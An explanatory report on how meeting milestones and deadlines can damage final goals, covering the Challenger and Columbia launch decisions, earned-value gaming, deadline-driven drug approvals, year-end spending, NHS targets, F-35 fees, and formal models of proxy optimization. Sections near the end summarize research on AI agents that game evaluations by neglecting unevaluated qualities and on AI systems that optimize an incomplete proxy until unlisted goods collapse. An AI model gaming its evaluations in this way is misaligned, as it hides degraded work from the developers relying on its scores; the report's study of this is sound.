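On January 27, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F for the planned launch time. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that a new temperature limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

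Thiokol's managers asked for a break. While they talked privately, the most senior of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later, Thiokol recommended launching. Lund testified that NASA had always made the company prove it was ready to fly, but that this time he felt he had to prove the boosters would fail, which he could not do.

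The launch director and the three senior officials whom the Rogers Commission asked about Thiokol's objection had not heard of it before the launch. The Commission was surprised that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger lifted off the next morning.

The engineers had stronger evidence than anyone presented that evening. The managers compared only the flights with damaged field joints, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F in no obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, the data showed damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

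### Pressure, silence or habit?

The Rogers Commission mainly blamed poor communication. It called the decision to launch flawed because the people who made it did not know the recent history of the seals or the engineers' continuing opposition. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the charge that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. If poor communication is the main explanation, well-informed officials would have stopped the flight. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have done so.

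Thomas said this after seven people had died, however, and an earlier briefing suggests that information alone would not have been enough. On August 19, 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of erosion. They said that the lack of a good backup seal was a critical matter but that it was safe to continue flying, and the flights continued. The briefing is imperfect evidence because its conclusions did not mention cold.

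The House Committee on Science and Technology used the same briefing when it disagreed with the Commission's emphasis. It found no evidence that the outcome would have been different if senior officials had heard about the telephone conference. It considered the underlying problem to be several years of poor technical decisions, and it concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had created pressure that directly contributed to unsafe launches. The committee, which had authorized the shuttle's funds, accepted that Congress had helped create the pressure.

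If schedule pressure was the main cause, we would expect NASA to have preferred remedies that let it keep flying. In 1985 it did. Nobody proposed grounding the shuttles, and NASA chose a 27-month repair program that let flights continue. Its contracts encouraged the same choice. Thiokol could earn a fee of perhaps $75 million by keeping costs down, although NASA could penalize it for late deliveries or for an accident that its boosters caused. The company that prepared the shuttles between flights could earn up to 14% of its contract's value mainly by limiting costs, but at most 1% from the award based partly on its safety record.

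The flight rate is less useful for explaining how the trouble began. Thiokol and NASA kept the joint design before any shuttle had flown, and they accepted the first erosion in a year with only two flights. Managers were also willing to disrupt the schedule for other hazards. They called off a launch on January 27 because of crosswinds, and they stopped landing shuttles in Florida after a tire burst in April 1985. Mulloy's remark about launching in April may explain part of why they treated the seals differently, because waiting for the wind meant a day's delay and a temperature limit might have meant months. Even so, they probably thought the seals were less dangerous than the crosswinds, and schedule pressure alone does not explain why.

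The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to learn whether the launch was a case of misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that she defined misconduct as breaking rules, so she looked for violations. After years in the archives, she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that much of what looked like rule-breaking, including the waivers, had followed NASA's own procedures. Each time the engineers found damage, they analyzed it and recorded a reason to think the next flight would be safe. When that flight returned, its damage became part of what they considered normal.

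Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, pressure to keep flying influenced which risks seemed reasonable, every day for years. She did not find that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to meet a launch date.

Her explanation predicts that the engineers who opposed this launch had accepted earlier ones by similar reasoning, and they had. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who argued hard for a delay, testified that he had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience. He and his colleagues proposed 53°F as the lower limit because a shuttle had flown at that temperature and returned, although gas had leaked past its seals more severely than on any other flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette.

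Vaughan's account fits the six months before the disaster less well. By then, neither Boisjoly nor Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, regarded the damage as normal. Boisjoly had warned his superiors at Thiokol in July 1985 that a failed field joint could kill a crew. Ebeling thought the company should ship no more boosters until it had fixed the seals, but admitted that he had not told the right people. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report the launch constraint to the next level of management, which apparently never heard of it.

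Normalization therefore best explains how NASA came to fly with damaged seals for four years. Schedule pressure better explains why it did not stop flying in the summer of 1985, when its contractor's engineers were warning of a catastrophe and a halt would have meant giving up the planned flight rate.

### Columbia and the February 2004 deadline

NASA redesigned the joint after the accident, and no booster joint failed on any of the 110 later shuttle flights. The last flight of the shuttle Columbia was a harder test of NASA's management. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing.

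By then NASA was flying about half as often as in 1985. Its most important milestone was February 19, 2004, the launch date it had committed to for Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station. Node 2 would complete the core of the American part of the station. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to the launch date.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report of August 2003 found that this deadline left no room in the schedule for unexpected problems. NASA planned four flights in the last five months before the deadline, which would have required about as much preparation work as it was doing just before the Challenger accident. The Board was more cautious about whether the deadline had contributed to the loss of Columbia. It concluded that the deadline may have begun to influence managers' decisions, including one about an earlier foam strike. In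 October 2002, a booster was hit by foam from the same part of the tank as the foam that later struck Columbia. Managers did not classify the strike as an anomaly, a classification that would have required a solution before the next flight. They launched two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, while engineers were still studying the problem.

The foam's history resembles that of the O-rings. NASA's original requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit the shuttle, yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. As the shuttles kept returning, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Board observed that the engineers had been left to prove that the shuttle was in danger, much as Lund had felt in 1986. It concluded that NASA's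 culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Its remedies included a technical authority independent of the program's schedule.

Columbia supports Vaughan's explanation more than it supports the deadline as the main cause. Foam losses began with the first shuttle flight, more than 20 years before the Node 2 date, and Columbia's final mission was a science flight that carried nothing to the station. But declaring the October 2002 foam loss an anomaly would have threatened the deadline, which gave managers a reason not to do so.

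### Two accidents in hindsight

The investigators of both accidents had the benefit, which the managers lacked, of knowing which warnings had turned out to matter. In January 1986 the seals were one of many worries. The House Committee on Science and Technology also reported cracked turbine blades in the main engines and brake damage that dated from early in the program. The flight before Challenger's had returned with major brake damage, and the manager responsible learned of it one day before Challenger's launch. If the brakes had caused the disaster, an inquiry would probably have found neglected memos about them too.

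NASA had flown 24 times under growing schedule pressure without losing a shuttle, and nobody can repeat January 1986 with a lower flight rate. This case is therefore not enough to establish how often such pressure leads to disaster, or how much of this disaster it explains. But it does show that a milestone can do harm even if nobody meets it or lies about it. NASA kept launching by using up spare parts, training time and the weeks it needed to study the previous flight, none of which the flight count measured. To separate the effect of a deadline from other causes, researchers need to study many projects, including some that never had a deadline.

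## How do ordinary projects and agencies meet deadlines at the goal's expense?

Drug regulators, government buyers and hospitals make thousands of decisions under deadlines, so researchers can compare the decisions people make close to a deadline with those they make at other times. These comparisons show that behavior changes near a deadline, but their findings on how much harm this does are less consistent. In English hospitals, the targets brought a real improvement along with the gaming.

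Big engineering projects are too few and too different to compare in this way, but many of them score their progress by the same standard method. Simple arithmetic shows how a project can score well by that method without finishing anything.

### Earned value

The US Department of Defense issued its first criteria for contractors' earned value management systems in 1967, according to *Effective earned value management* (Shepherd, 2010). In this method, a manager gives every task a budget. On any given date, the planned value is the total budget of the work due by then, and the earned value is the total budget of the work done. Earned value divided by planned value gives the schedule performance index, which is 1 for a project on schedule and less than 1 for a late one. A second index divides earned value by what the work cost.

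Shepherd gives the example of a parent who offers a teenager $20 to cut the lawn by 6 p.m. The teenager finishes in time, so the schedule index is 1. The parent also pays $2 for gas, so the cost index is 20/22, or 0.91. The overrun hardly matters for one lawn, but it would be an early warning in a three-year contract to cut every lawn in the township. "Value" here means only the budgeted cost of the work, so a badly cut lawn would count for the same $20.

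Many tasks are unfinished when a report is due, so managers need a rule for giving them credit. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes several in its *EVM Process*. One gives no credit until a task is finished, and another gives half when the task starts and half when it ends.

Suppose a project has ten tasks worth 10 points each. Five should be finished by now, and the other five should not have started, so the planned value is 50. One team has finished the five tasks that were due. Another has started all ten and finished none.

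| Rule | Five finished, none open | Ten open, none finished |
|---|---|---|
| Half the credit at the start | 50 points, index 1.0 | 50 points, index 1.0 |
| All the credit at the end | 50 points, index 1.0 | 0 points, index 0 |

Under the half-credit rule, both teams have a perfect schedule score. The team that finished nothing may look more efficient. If opening a task takes 2 points' worth of labor, that team has used 20 points and earned 50, for a cost index of 2.5.

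The illusion does not last, because the team can earn no more points until it finishes a task. If it has finished none by the time all ten are due, the planned value will be 100 and the index will have fallen to 0.5. GAO therefore limits the half-credit rule to tasks that should start and end within two reporting periods. For longer tasks, it recommends splitting the credit among several milestones, with at least one in each period. This shortens the time a team can look productive by opening tasks, but it does not measure the quality of the finished work.

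Managers can also distort the plan they measure progress against. GAO warns that front-loaded plans give early tasks too much of the budget and later ones too little, which hides trouble until it is hard to correct. In a "rubber baseline", managers keep changing the budget to match what they have spent. Some work, such as program management, counts as progress simply because time passes, and GAO advises a closer look if such work exceeds about 15% of the budget.

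The date against which progress is measured also matters. NASA had publicly committed to launching its Space Launch System rocket by November 2018, but it measured its contractors' progress against an internal goal of December 2017. The data were therefore of little use in judging whether the agency would meet its commitment.

Shepherd thinks earned value works when managers use it to find problems and fails when they treat it as a score. The F/A-18 fighter program of the mid-1990s used earned value very successfully, and government and contractor managers saw informal figures every week. The Navy's A-12 attack aircraft program also had a system that met the official criteria, but its managers apparently did not use it, and the Secretary of Defense canceled the program in 1991. Two programs are too few to establish Shepherd's general claim.

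### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing new drugs, and in return the agency accepted review deadlines. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The paper found that the law had concentrated approvals in the last weeks before the deadlines.

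The drugs approved near a deadline also had more safety problems later. In the figures first published, their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times those of other drugs, and their odds of later needing the FDA's strongest type of warning were 4.4 times as high. Companies withdraw few drugs, so these estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

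In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and linked this to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out other likely causes. When they corrected the data and added those causes, the link between deadlines and safety was no longer robust or statistically significant. Whether formal deadlines make drugs less safe is therefore unsettled.

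The evidence about informal deadlines is stronger. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied when regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea approve drugs during the year. December had 18.64% of the approvals, while the other months averaged about 7.4%. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. The researchers knew of no country that formally evaluates its drug regulators on year-end output, and they think the regulators wanted to clear their desks before the next period.

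The drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths, than other drugs for the same type of disease approved in the same year. The December drugs were no more novel than the others, which is evidence against the possibility that regulators left the hardest cases until then. Companies also did not seem to time their applications to get a December review. When a regulator had approved few drugs earlier in the year, its December surge was larger and the drugs approved in it had even more adverse effects. These findings fit rushed reviews better than differences in the drugs.

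In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers suggest that regulators in a hurry would approve drugs rather than reject them because everyone can see the number of approvals immediately, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear. They estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not observe how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, so the estimate leaves out that benefit.

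### Budgets that expire

The US government's fiscal year ends on September 30, and much of the money an agency has not committed by then expires. The agency has good reason to save some money for emergencies. If no emergency comes, it must find something to buy in September, and even a poor project is worth more to it than money it is about to lose.

Liebman and Mahoney (2017) tested the question in their title, *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, on federal contracts. Their data cover $2.6 trillion of spending from 2004 to 2009, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Expiring Budgets and Spending Sprees*. Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week before it, which works out to nearly 9% of the year's spending in one week.

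A surge in spending may not be wasteful, so the researchers also looked at quality ratings for $130 billion of information technology projects. The working-paper version (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) reports that year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely as other projects to have a rating below the middle of the scale.

The Justice Department could carry unused technology money over to the next year. Its technology spending did not surge at the end of the year, and its project quality did not drop. This is what we would expect if the expiry date causes the problem, though a single agency may differ from the others in many ways. The 2013 version calculates that letting agencies keep unspent money would raise the value of the spending by up to 13%.

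### Quarterly earnings

Company executives face a similar deadline every three months, when investors compare earnings with the previous year's figure and with analysts' forecasts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and asked what they would do if their company were about to miss its earnings target. About 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% would delay a new project, even if this meant a small loss of value. Asked separately, 78% said they would give up some long-run value to make earnings smoother.

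Cutting research or maintenance raises a company's earnings for the quarter, because most of that spending counts as a cost in the quarter when the company spends it. The benefits would have come later, so their loss does not appear in the earnings figure that investors are watching.

The answers are about hypothetical choices, so they do not show how often companies do this or how much value they lose. Still, the number of executives who would admit to it is striking. Some defended the practice in interviews, saying that investors punish a missed target so severely that a company does better to accept a small loss of long-run value. If they are right, an executive who refused to cut research might harm the shareholders, and the problem lies in how investors use the target.

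### Hospital waiting times in England

In the early 2000s, patients in England's National Health Service (NHS) often waited more than a year for routine surgery. The government set maximum waits and lowered them in steps, to six months by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's results, and managers whose hospitals did badly could lose their jobs.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence of gaming under this and related targets:

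- **Eye clinics.** A hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. By one estimate, at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result.
- **Emergency departments.** Hospitals had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival. Some left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target.
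- **Ambulances.** Crews were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Some services recorded a suspiciously large number of arrivals just inside eight minutes and very few just after, and about a third of services had "corrected" their times.

Such cases leave open whether patients as a whole waited less. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the targets. The share of patients on the waiting list who had waited longer than six, nine or twelve months fell in England relative to Scotland. The researchers found this relative fall whichever Scottish and English data they used, though its size varied.

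*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, a 2010 paper by the same group, looked for the hidden harm we would expect from gaming. It found no sign that hospitals had taken effort away from less closely monitored care, or that patients were in worse health when they left.

Both sets of findings can be true. A hospital with 1,000 patients waiting too long might treat 400 of them sooner and remove another 50 from the count by altering its records. An auditor who reported fraud and an economist who reported shorter waits would both be right. The averages are also unlikely to reveal a local disaster, since 25 patients at one eye hospital are very few among the millions the NHS treats.

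The waiting-time target had an advantage over a count of seedlings or a tonnage of steel because patients want shorter waits for their own sake. A hospital that met the target honestly had already achieved part of the goal. The worst harm in Bristol occurred because the target covered the wait for a first appointment but not for follow-up appointments. A target for follow-ups would have closed that gap, though hospitals might then have cut back on something else.

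### Fighter jets and on-time fees

The F-35 is a stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin, with engines from Pratt & Whitney. Task & Purpose reported that through 2022 Lockheed delivered most of the aircraft on time or less than a month late on average. In 2023, 89 of 98 were late. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that all 110 aircraft delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before. All 123 engines were also late, by an average of 155 days, up from 68.

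Over the same period, the program paid Lockheed hundreds of millions of dollars in performance fees, some of them for delivering on time. For aircraft delivered between 2021 and 2024, the contract let Lockheed earn part of the on-time fee if an aircraft was up to 60 days late, with the amount shrinking each day. After 60 days Lockheed earned none of it, so the fee gave the company no reason to deliver an aircraft 61 days late rather than 238.

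When officials saw that Lockheed would earn almost none of the on-time fee for the next batch, they changed the contract. They redirected more than $100 million to improving Lockheed's software laboratories and a similar amount to repairs, new hardware and test equipment. Officials believed problems in these areas were causing the delays, so the money may have been well spent. But a fee is a weak incentive to meet a target if the contractor can miss the target and still earn the fee in another way.

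Pratt & Whitney could earn fees for passing quality tests and for assembling engines quickly. It did well on both, and these fees far outweighed the $10 million or so it lost for late deliveries. Its suppliers were late with parts, which delayed the start of production by four months, but an engine can still be assembled quickly once its parts arrive.

The number of jets delivered also stopped showing how many were ready for combat. The delays came mainly from a package of new computers and software called Technology Refresh 3. More than 100 jets might have ended up parked at Lockheed's factories waiting for it, so in July 2024 the program began accepting jets that could not fight. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 of them. The services knew what they were getting and used the jets for training, and the program withheld about $5 million for each one.

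A later audit, GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), found a similar problem with fees for keeping the jets ready to fly. Between 2020 and 2023, the program paid incentive fees for performance that did not match what the military services required. The share of time the jets could perform all their missions fell from 38% in fiscal year 2021 to 25% in 2025.

The F-35 audits do not include a comparable program without such fees, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the drug or budget studies. The new software and missing parts would have delayed the aircraft under almost any contract. The 238 days include time that jets spent in storage, so the figure overstates how much production itself had slowed. GAO concludes only that the fees failed to get the jets delivered on time, not that they made the jets late.

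The 2025 production figures are the latest public ones. According to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026), GAO finished its 2026 review, but the Pentagon blocked its publication for the first time in more than two decades of annual reviews.

### Near the line and out of sight

Distortion is greatest close to the point where a small change earns a large reward. It appears in the last week of September, in December and at the eighth minute of an ambulance call. An executive whose company is comfortably above its earnings forecast has much less reason to cut research. Auditors can therefore look for too many cases just inside a threshold and too few just outside it.

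Such a pattern does not prove harm, since people also hurry to finish good work before a deadline. Any harm falls on something the target does not count, such as a drug's side effects, the quality of a software project or a second eye appointment. NASA's flight rate likewise did not count spare parts or training. To find the harm, somebody has to measure these things separately, and a drug's side effects may take years to appear.

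## When does meeting every milestone make the final result worse?

Meeting a milestone can make the final result worse when people do it by using up something the program will need later but the milestone does not measure. Economists and computer scientists have modeled when this happens and when steering by a partial measure is harmless. Their models also suggest a way to write milestones that protects the long-run goal even if the manager plans only one stage ahead.

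### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how to pay someone with several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher who drills pupils in basic skills and also teaches them to think, when a test can measure only the basic skills.

Let t₁ be the teacher's effort on basic skills and t₂ the effort on thinking. The test result is t₁ + ε, where ε is a random error with variance σ². The school pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each point on the test. The two efforts bring the school a benefit B and cost the teacher C in time and fatigue. The number r says how much the teacher dislikes uncertain pay, which makes the risk in the bonus cost ½rα²σ². The teacher chooses the efforts that give the most pay for the least cost. The best bonus rate maximizes B − C − ½rα²σ², and it works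 out as:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value of a little more drill, and B₂ is the value of a little more thinking instruction. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ shows how much more tiring one becomes when the teacher does more of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of thinking instruction the teacher drops for each extra unit of drill. The numerator is the value of the extra drill minus the value of the thinking instruction it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus if the test is noisy or the teacher dislikes risk.

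Suppose an extra hour of drill is worth $20 to the school, takes half an hour away from thinking instruction, and shows up perfectly on the test. If an hour of thinking instruction is also worth $20, the best bonus is $10 per hour of drill. If it is worth $40, the best bonus is zero. At still higher values the formula gives a negative bonus, but a teacher could then earn more by letting scores fall on purpose, so the school should pay no bonus. If drill makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus than if the two were unrelated.

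The conflict is sharpest when the worker can shift freely between the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a building contractor whose attention to detail nobody can measure, although the job is worthless without it. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and does not mind how it is divided between speed and detail. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then shifts all of the contractor's attention to speed. Under a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to refuse the homeowner's instructions, so that arrangement is best even if the contractor does not mind risk.

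This may explain why home remodeling contracts seldom include a bonus for timely completion, while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial buyers order more standardized work and can check its quality. A simpler explanation, also in the paper, is that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the clause.

In another version of the model, the unmeasured task is looking after an asset, such as a machine or a firm's reputation with its customers. An employee who earns a bonus for current output will neglect the asset, so the best contract again pays a fixed wage. A contractor who owns the asset bears the loss if it deteriorates, so the firm can safely tie the contractor's pay closely to output. Fast-food chains seem to follow this pattern. Franchise holders kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants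 typically had no explicit bonus. But an owner also bears the risk that the asset will lose value through bad luck.

An employer can also give the tasks to different people, tying pay closely to results for the person whose work is easy to measure and only loosely for the other. This works for selling and bookkeeping, but not for speed and care on the same weld, because the welder can always trade one for the other.

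### The same trade-off in AI agents

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI agents. An agent divides a limited amount of computation among several qualities of its work, and the developer's evaluation covers only some of them. Let w be the value the developer places on a quality and r its weight in the evaluation (this r is unrelated to the teacher's dislike of risk). Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's real goal, drives the agent's behavior. The agent then gives an evaluated quality a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w and an unevaluated one only (1 − λ)w.

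The paper proves that such an agent puts too little effort into the unevaluated qualities and that the overall result is worse than it could be. The theorem does not give the size of the loss. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers one of them at its proper weight, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ at 0.5, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of evenly, which lowers total quality by only 5%. With λ at 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is about 23%.

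A second theorem concerns agents that use many tools, such as a web browser or a database. Wang and Huang assume that each tool, and a fixed share of the pairs of tools, adds a new quality to check. If every pair counts, ten tools produce at least 55 qualities and 100 tools produce at least 5,050. A developer who adds five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the qualities with ten tools, but only 10% with 100. The proof counts qualities without weighting them by importance, so the share covered could fall sharply even if the checks still cover most of what the developer cares about. Wang and Huang propose testing the prediction by giving the same AI model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody evaluates.

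### A ten-stage program

Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model was best suited to analyzing pay over a short period, such as a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. In a long program, neglect in one stage also reduces what the next stage can achieve. The model below, made for this report, illustrates this effect with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a program has ten stages. K measures its foundations, meaning everything that later work depends on, such as maintained machines, trained staff and sound designs. K starts at 1. In each stage, the manager puts a share a of the effort into visible output and the rest into the foundations. The stage produces a × K of visible output, and K is then multiplied by 0.8 + 0.4(1 − a). The foundations shrink by 20% if they get no effort, stay the same if they get half, and grow by 20% if they get all of it.

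One manager puts everything into output (a = 1), and another puts in half (a = 0.5). Their total output so far would be:

| After stage | All effort on output | Half the effort on output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 4.16 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 4.33 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 5.00 |

The first manager is ahead at each of the first eight reviews but finishes behind, with foundations of 0.11 against the second manager's 1. If the first manager took another job after stage four, they would leave with a record of almost 50% more output than the second manager had produced by then. Neither manager cheats in this model, and every reported figure is accurate.

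Reviewers who looked at each stage separately would notice sooner, because the first manager's output drops below the second's in stage five. But a real program seldom has a comparable program to measure it against. Its reviewers would only see output falling by a fifth in every stage, and the manager could explain the decline by saying that the easy work was done.

This result depends on the program's length and on how much effort restores the foundations. In a program of four stages or fewer, putting everything into output is the best plan, provided nobody needs the foundations afterward. It is also the best plan for ten stages if effort does little to restore the foundations. With 0.1 instead of 0.4 in the formula, the first manager still produces 4.46, while the second produces only 2.68. In this model, milestones that count only output do harm when neglect carries over into later stages,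 effort could have prevented much of the loss, and enough stages remain for the loss to matter.

### Optimizing an incomplete list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about what happens when someone optimizes part of a goal without limit. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and the person's utility, U, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so the person cannot have more of everything. Each attribute i also has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. An AI system (the "robot") receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot keeps moving the world toward the highest possible proxy score.

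If the world reaches a stable state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could still raise its score by shifting resources from that attribute to one the proxy includes.

That may be tolerable if the lowest value is not very low. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is not tolerable. For every level of utility u, however bad, the possible states of the world with utility of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If this holds and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to any given u or below, whichever attributes the designer listed and however the robot goes about its work. Conversely, if the condition fails, then for some proxy and some level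 of utility, the robot can push the proxy as high as possible without utility staying below that level.

The proof of the theorem starts with the states that have utility of at least u. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can raise its score by shifting a little from a missing attribute to a listed one. Every state with that higher score must have utility below u, because no state in the set scores that high. A robot that keeps raising its score will therefore end up with utility below u.

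The condition holds, for example, when each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, each additional unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and each attribute has diminishing returns, with its benefit per unit of resources falling toward zero as the attribute grows.

The paper gives the example of a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7, so utility is 16. The designers tell the system to raise revenue and engagement. Utility peaks at 20, when all four numbers reach 5. But the system is still rewarded for raising revenue and engagement, and this reward is highest when they reach about 7.1 each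 and the other two fall to zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

The first part of that change was a real improvement, and designers who stopped the system halfway would have been pleased with the result. The theorem describes optimization that continues indefinitely and does not give the point at which a particular program starts getting worse.

Designers can also change the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this is not enough by itself, because in the worst case a robot could destroy a great deal of something unlisted for a tiny gain in its score. The only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, however, the designers can list the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resources. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, as long as the change is small enough. The designers can keep updating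 the list this way until the best unlisted attribute is worth as much as the least valuable listed one. This requires that the robot change the world no faster than they can respond. If the robot can also hold the unlisted attributes constant, the designers can reach the best possible state by listing the most and least valuable attributes at each step.

Soviet planners also kept revising their indicators, but according to Kushnirsky they took years to notice each fault and more years to act on it. If the theory is right, revising the measure was sensible and the delay caused much of the trouble. The theory also assumes that the designers can see the unlisted attributes well enough to know what they are now worth, so revising a target cannot protect foundations that nobody has inspected.

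### How often the measure is badly wrong

Unlike the theorem, which is about resources, a second line of work is about errors. Suppose the measured score is M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the gap between the score and the goal. A program that keeps only high scores will pick some cases with a high G and some with a large ξ. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that which of the two usually explains an extreme score depends on the tail of the gap, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. They become rare very quickly in a light-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, but remain fairly common in a heavy-tailed one, such as people's wealth.

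Suppose a ministry receives reports from 5,000 planting contractors. The best contractors plant three times the average, and one report in a thousand has a misplaced decimal point that multiplies the count by ten. If the ministry renews the contracts of the half that report the highest counts, these errors hardly matter. If it gives a prize for the single highest count, it will almost certainly reward an error and learn nothing about which contractor is best.

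When the gap is independent of the goal, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* summarizes the results as follows:

| | Light-tailed gap | Heavy-tailed gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Light-tailed goal** | Benign: the goal keeps rising | Weak: the goal stays below some limit |
| **Heavy-tailed goal** | No Goodhart effect | Depends on the shapes of the two tails |

In the benign case, selection still works, but the score becomes useless for ranking the best candidates. If the goal G and the gap ξ are normally distributed and G has twice the variance, about two thirds of an extreme score comes from G. Among the very highest scorers, the correlation between score and goal approaches zero, so an analyst who looked only at them might conclude that the measure had failed, even though these candidates would still be much better than average. The paper proves that selection also works when the goal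 and the gap are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the gap.

In the strong case, pushing the score up drives the goal down to its minimum. The paper constructs an example with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed gap in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, as they would if the most careless contractors also planted worst. In one version, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. A lighter tail on the gap makes the goal fall faster in this example, although a heavier tail does more damage when errors are independent. Managers therefore need to know both how often a measure is badly wrong and whether those errors tend to occur where the goal is low.

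*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems, because the harmless cases need special conditions and nobody can find the breaking point in advance. Not knowing the breaking point is a good argument for caution. But whether the special conditions are rare in practice is a judgment the mathematics does not settle, since few people have measured the tails of real milestones. The results also describe selection that keeps getting stronger, whereas a ministry that renews half its contractors selects only weakly, although the selection grows stronger over the years if it does this at every stage.

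### Charging for lost progress

Some rewards for intermediate progress are harmless for a different reason. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied how to add rewards that help an AI agent learn a long task without changing what it should learn to do. They give every position s a number Φ(s), called its potential. An agent that moves from s to s′ receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward equals the change in potential, which is negative when the potential falls.

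The extra rewards cancel out along any route. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which is multiplied by γ because it comes a step later, so its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the first move's +γΦ(s₁). The same happens at every later step. If the task goes on indefinitely with discounting, the last term fades to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. If there is no discounting and every route ends at the same goal, the goal's potential is left as well. In both cases, every plan's total changes by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of extra reward preserves the best plan in every environment.

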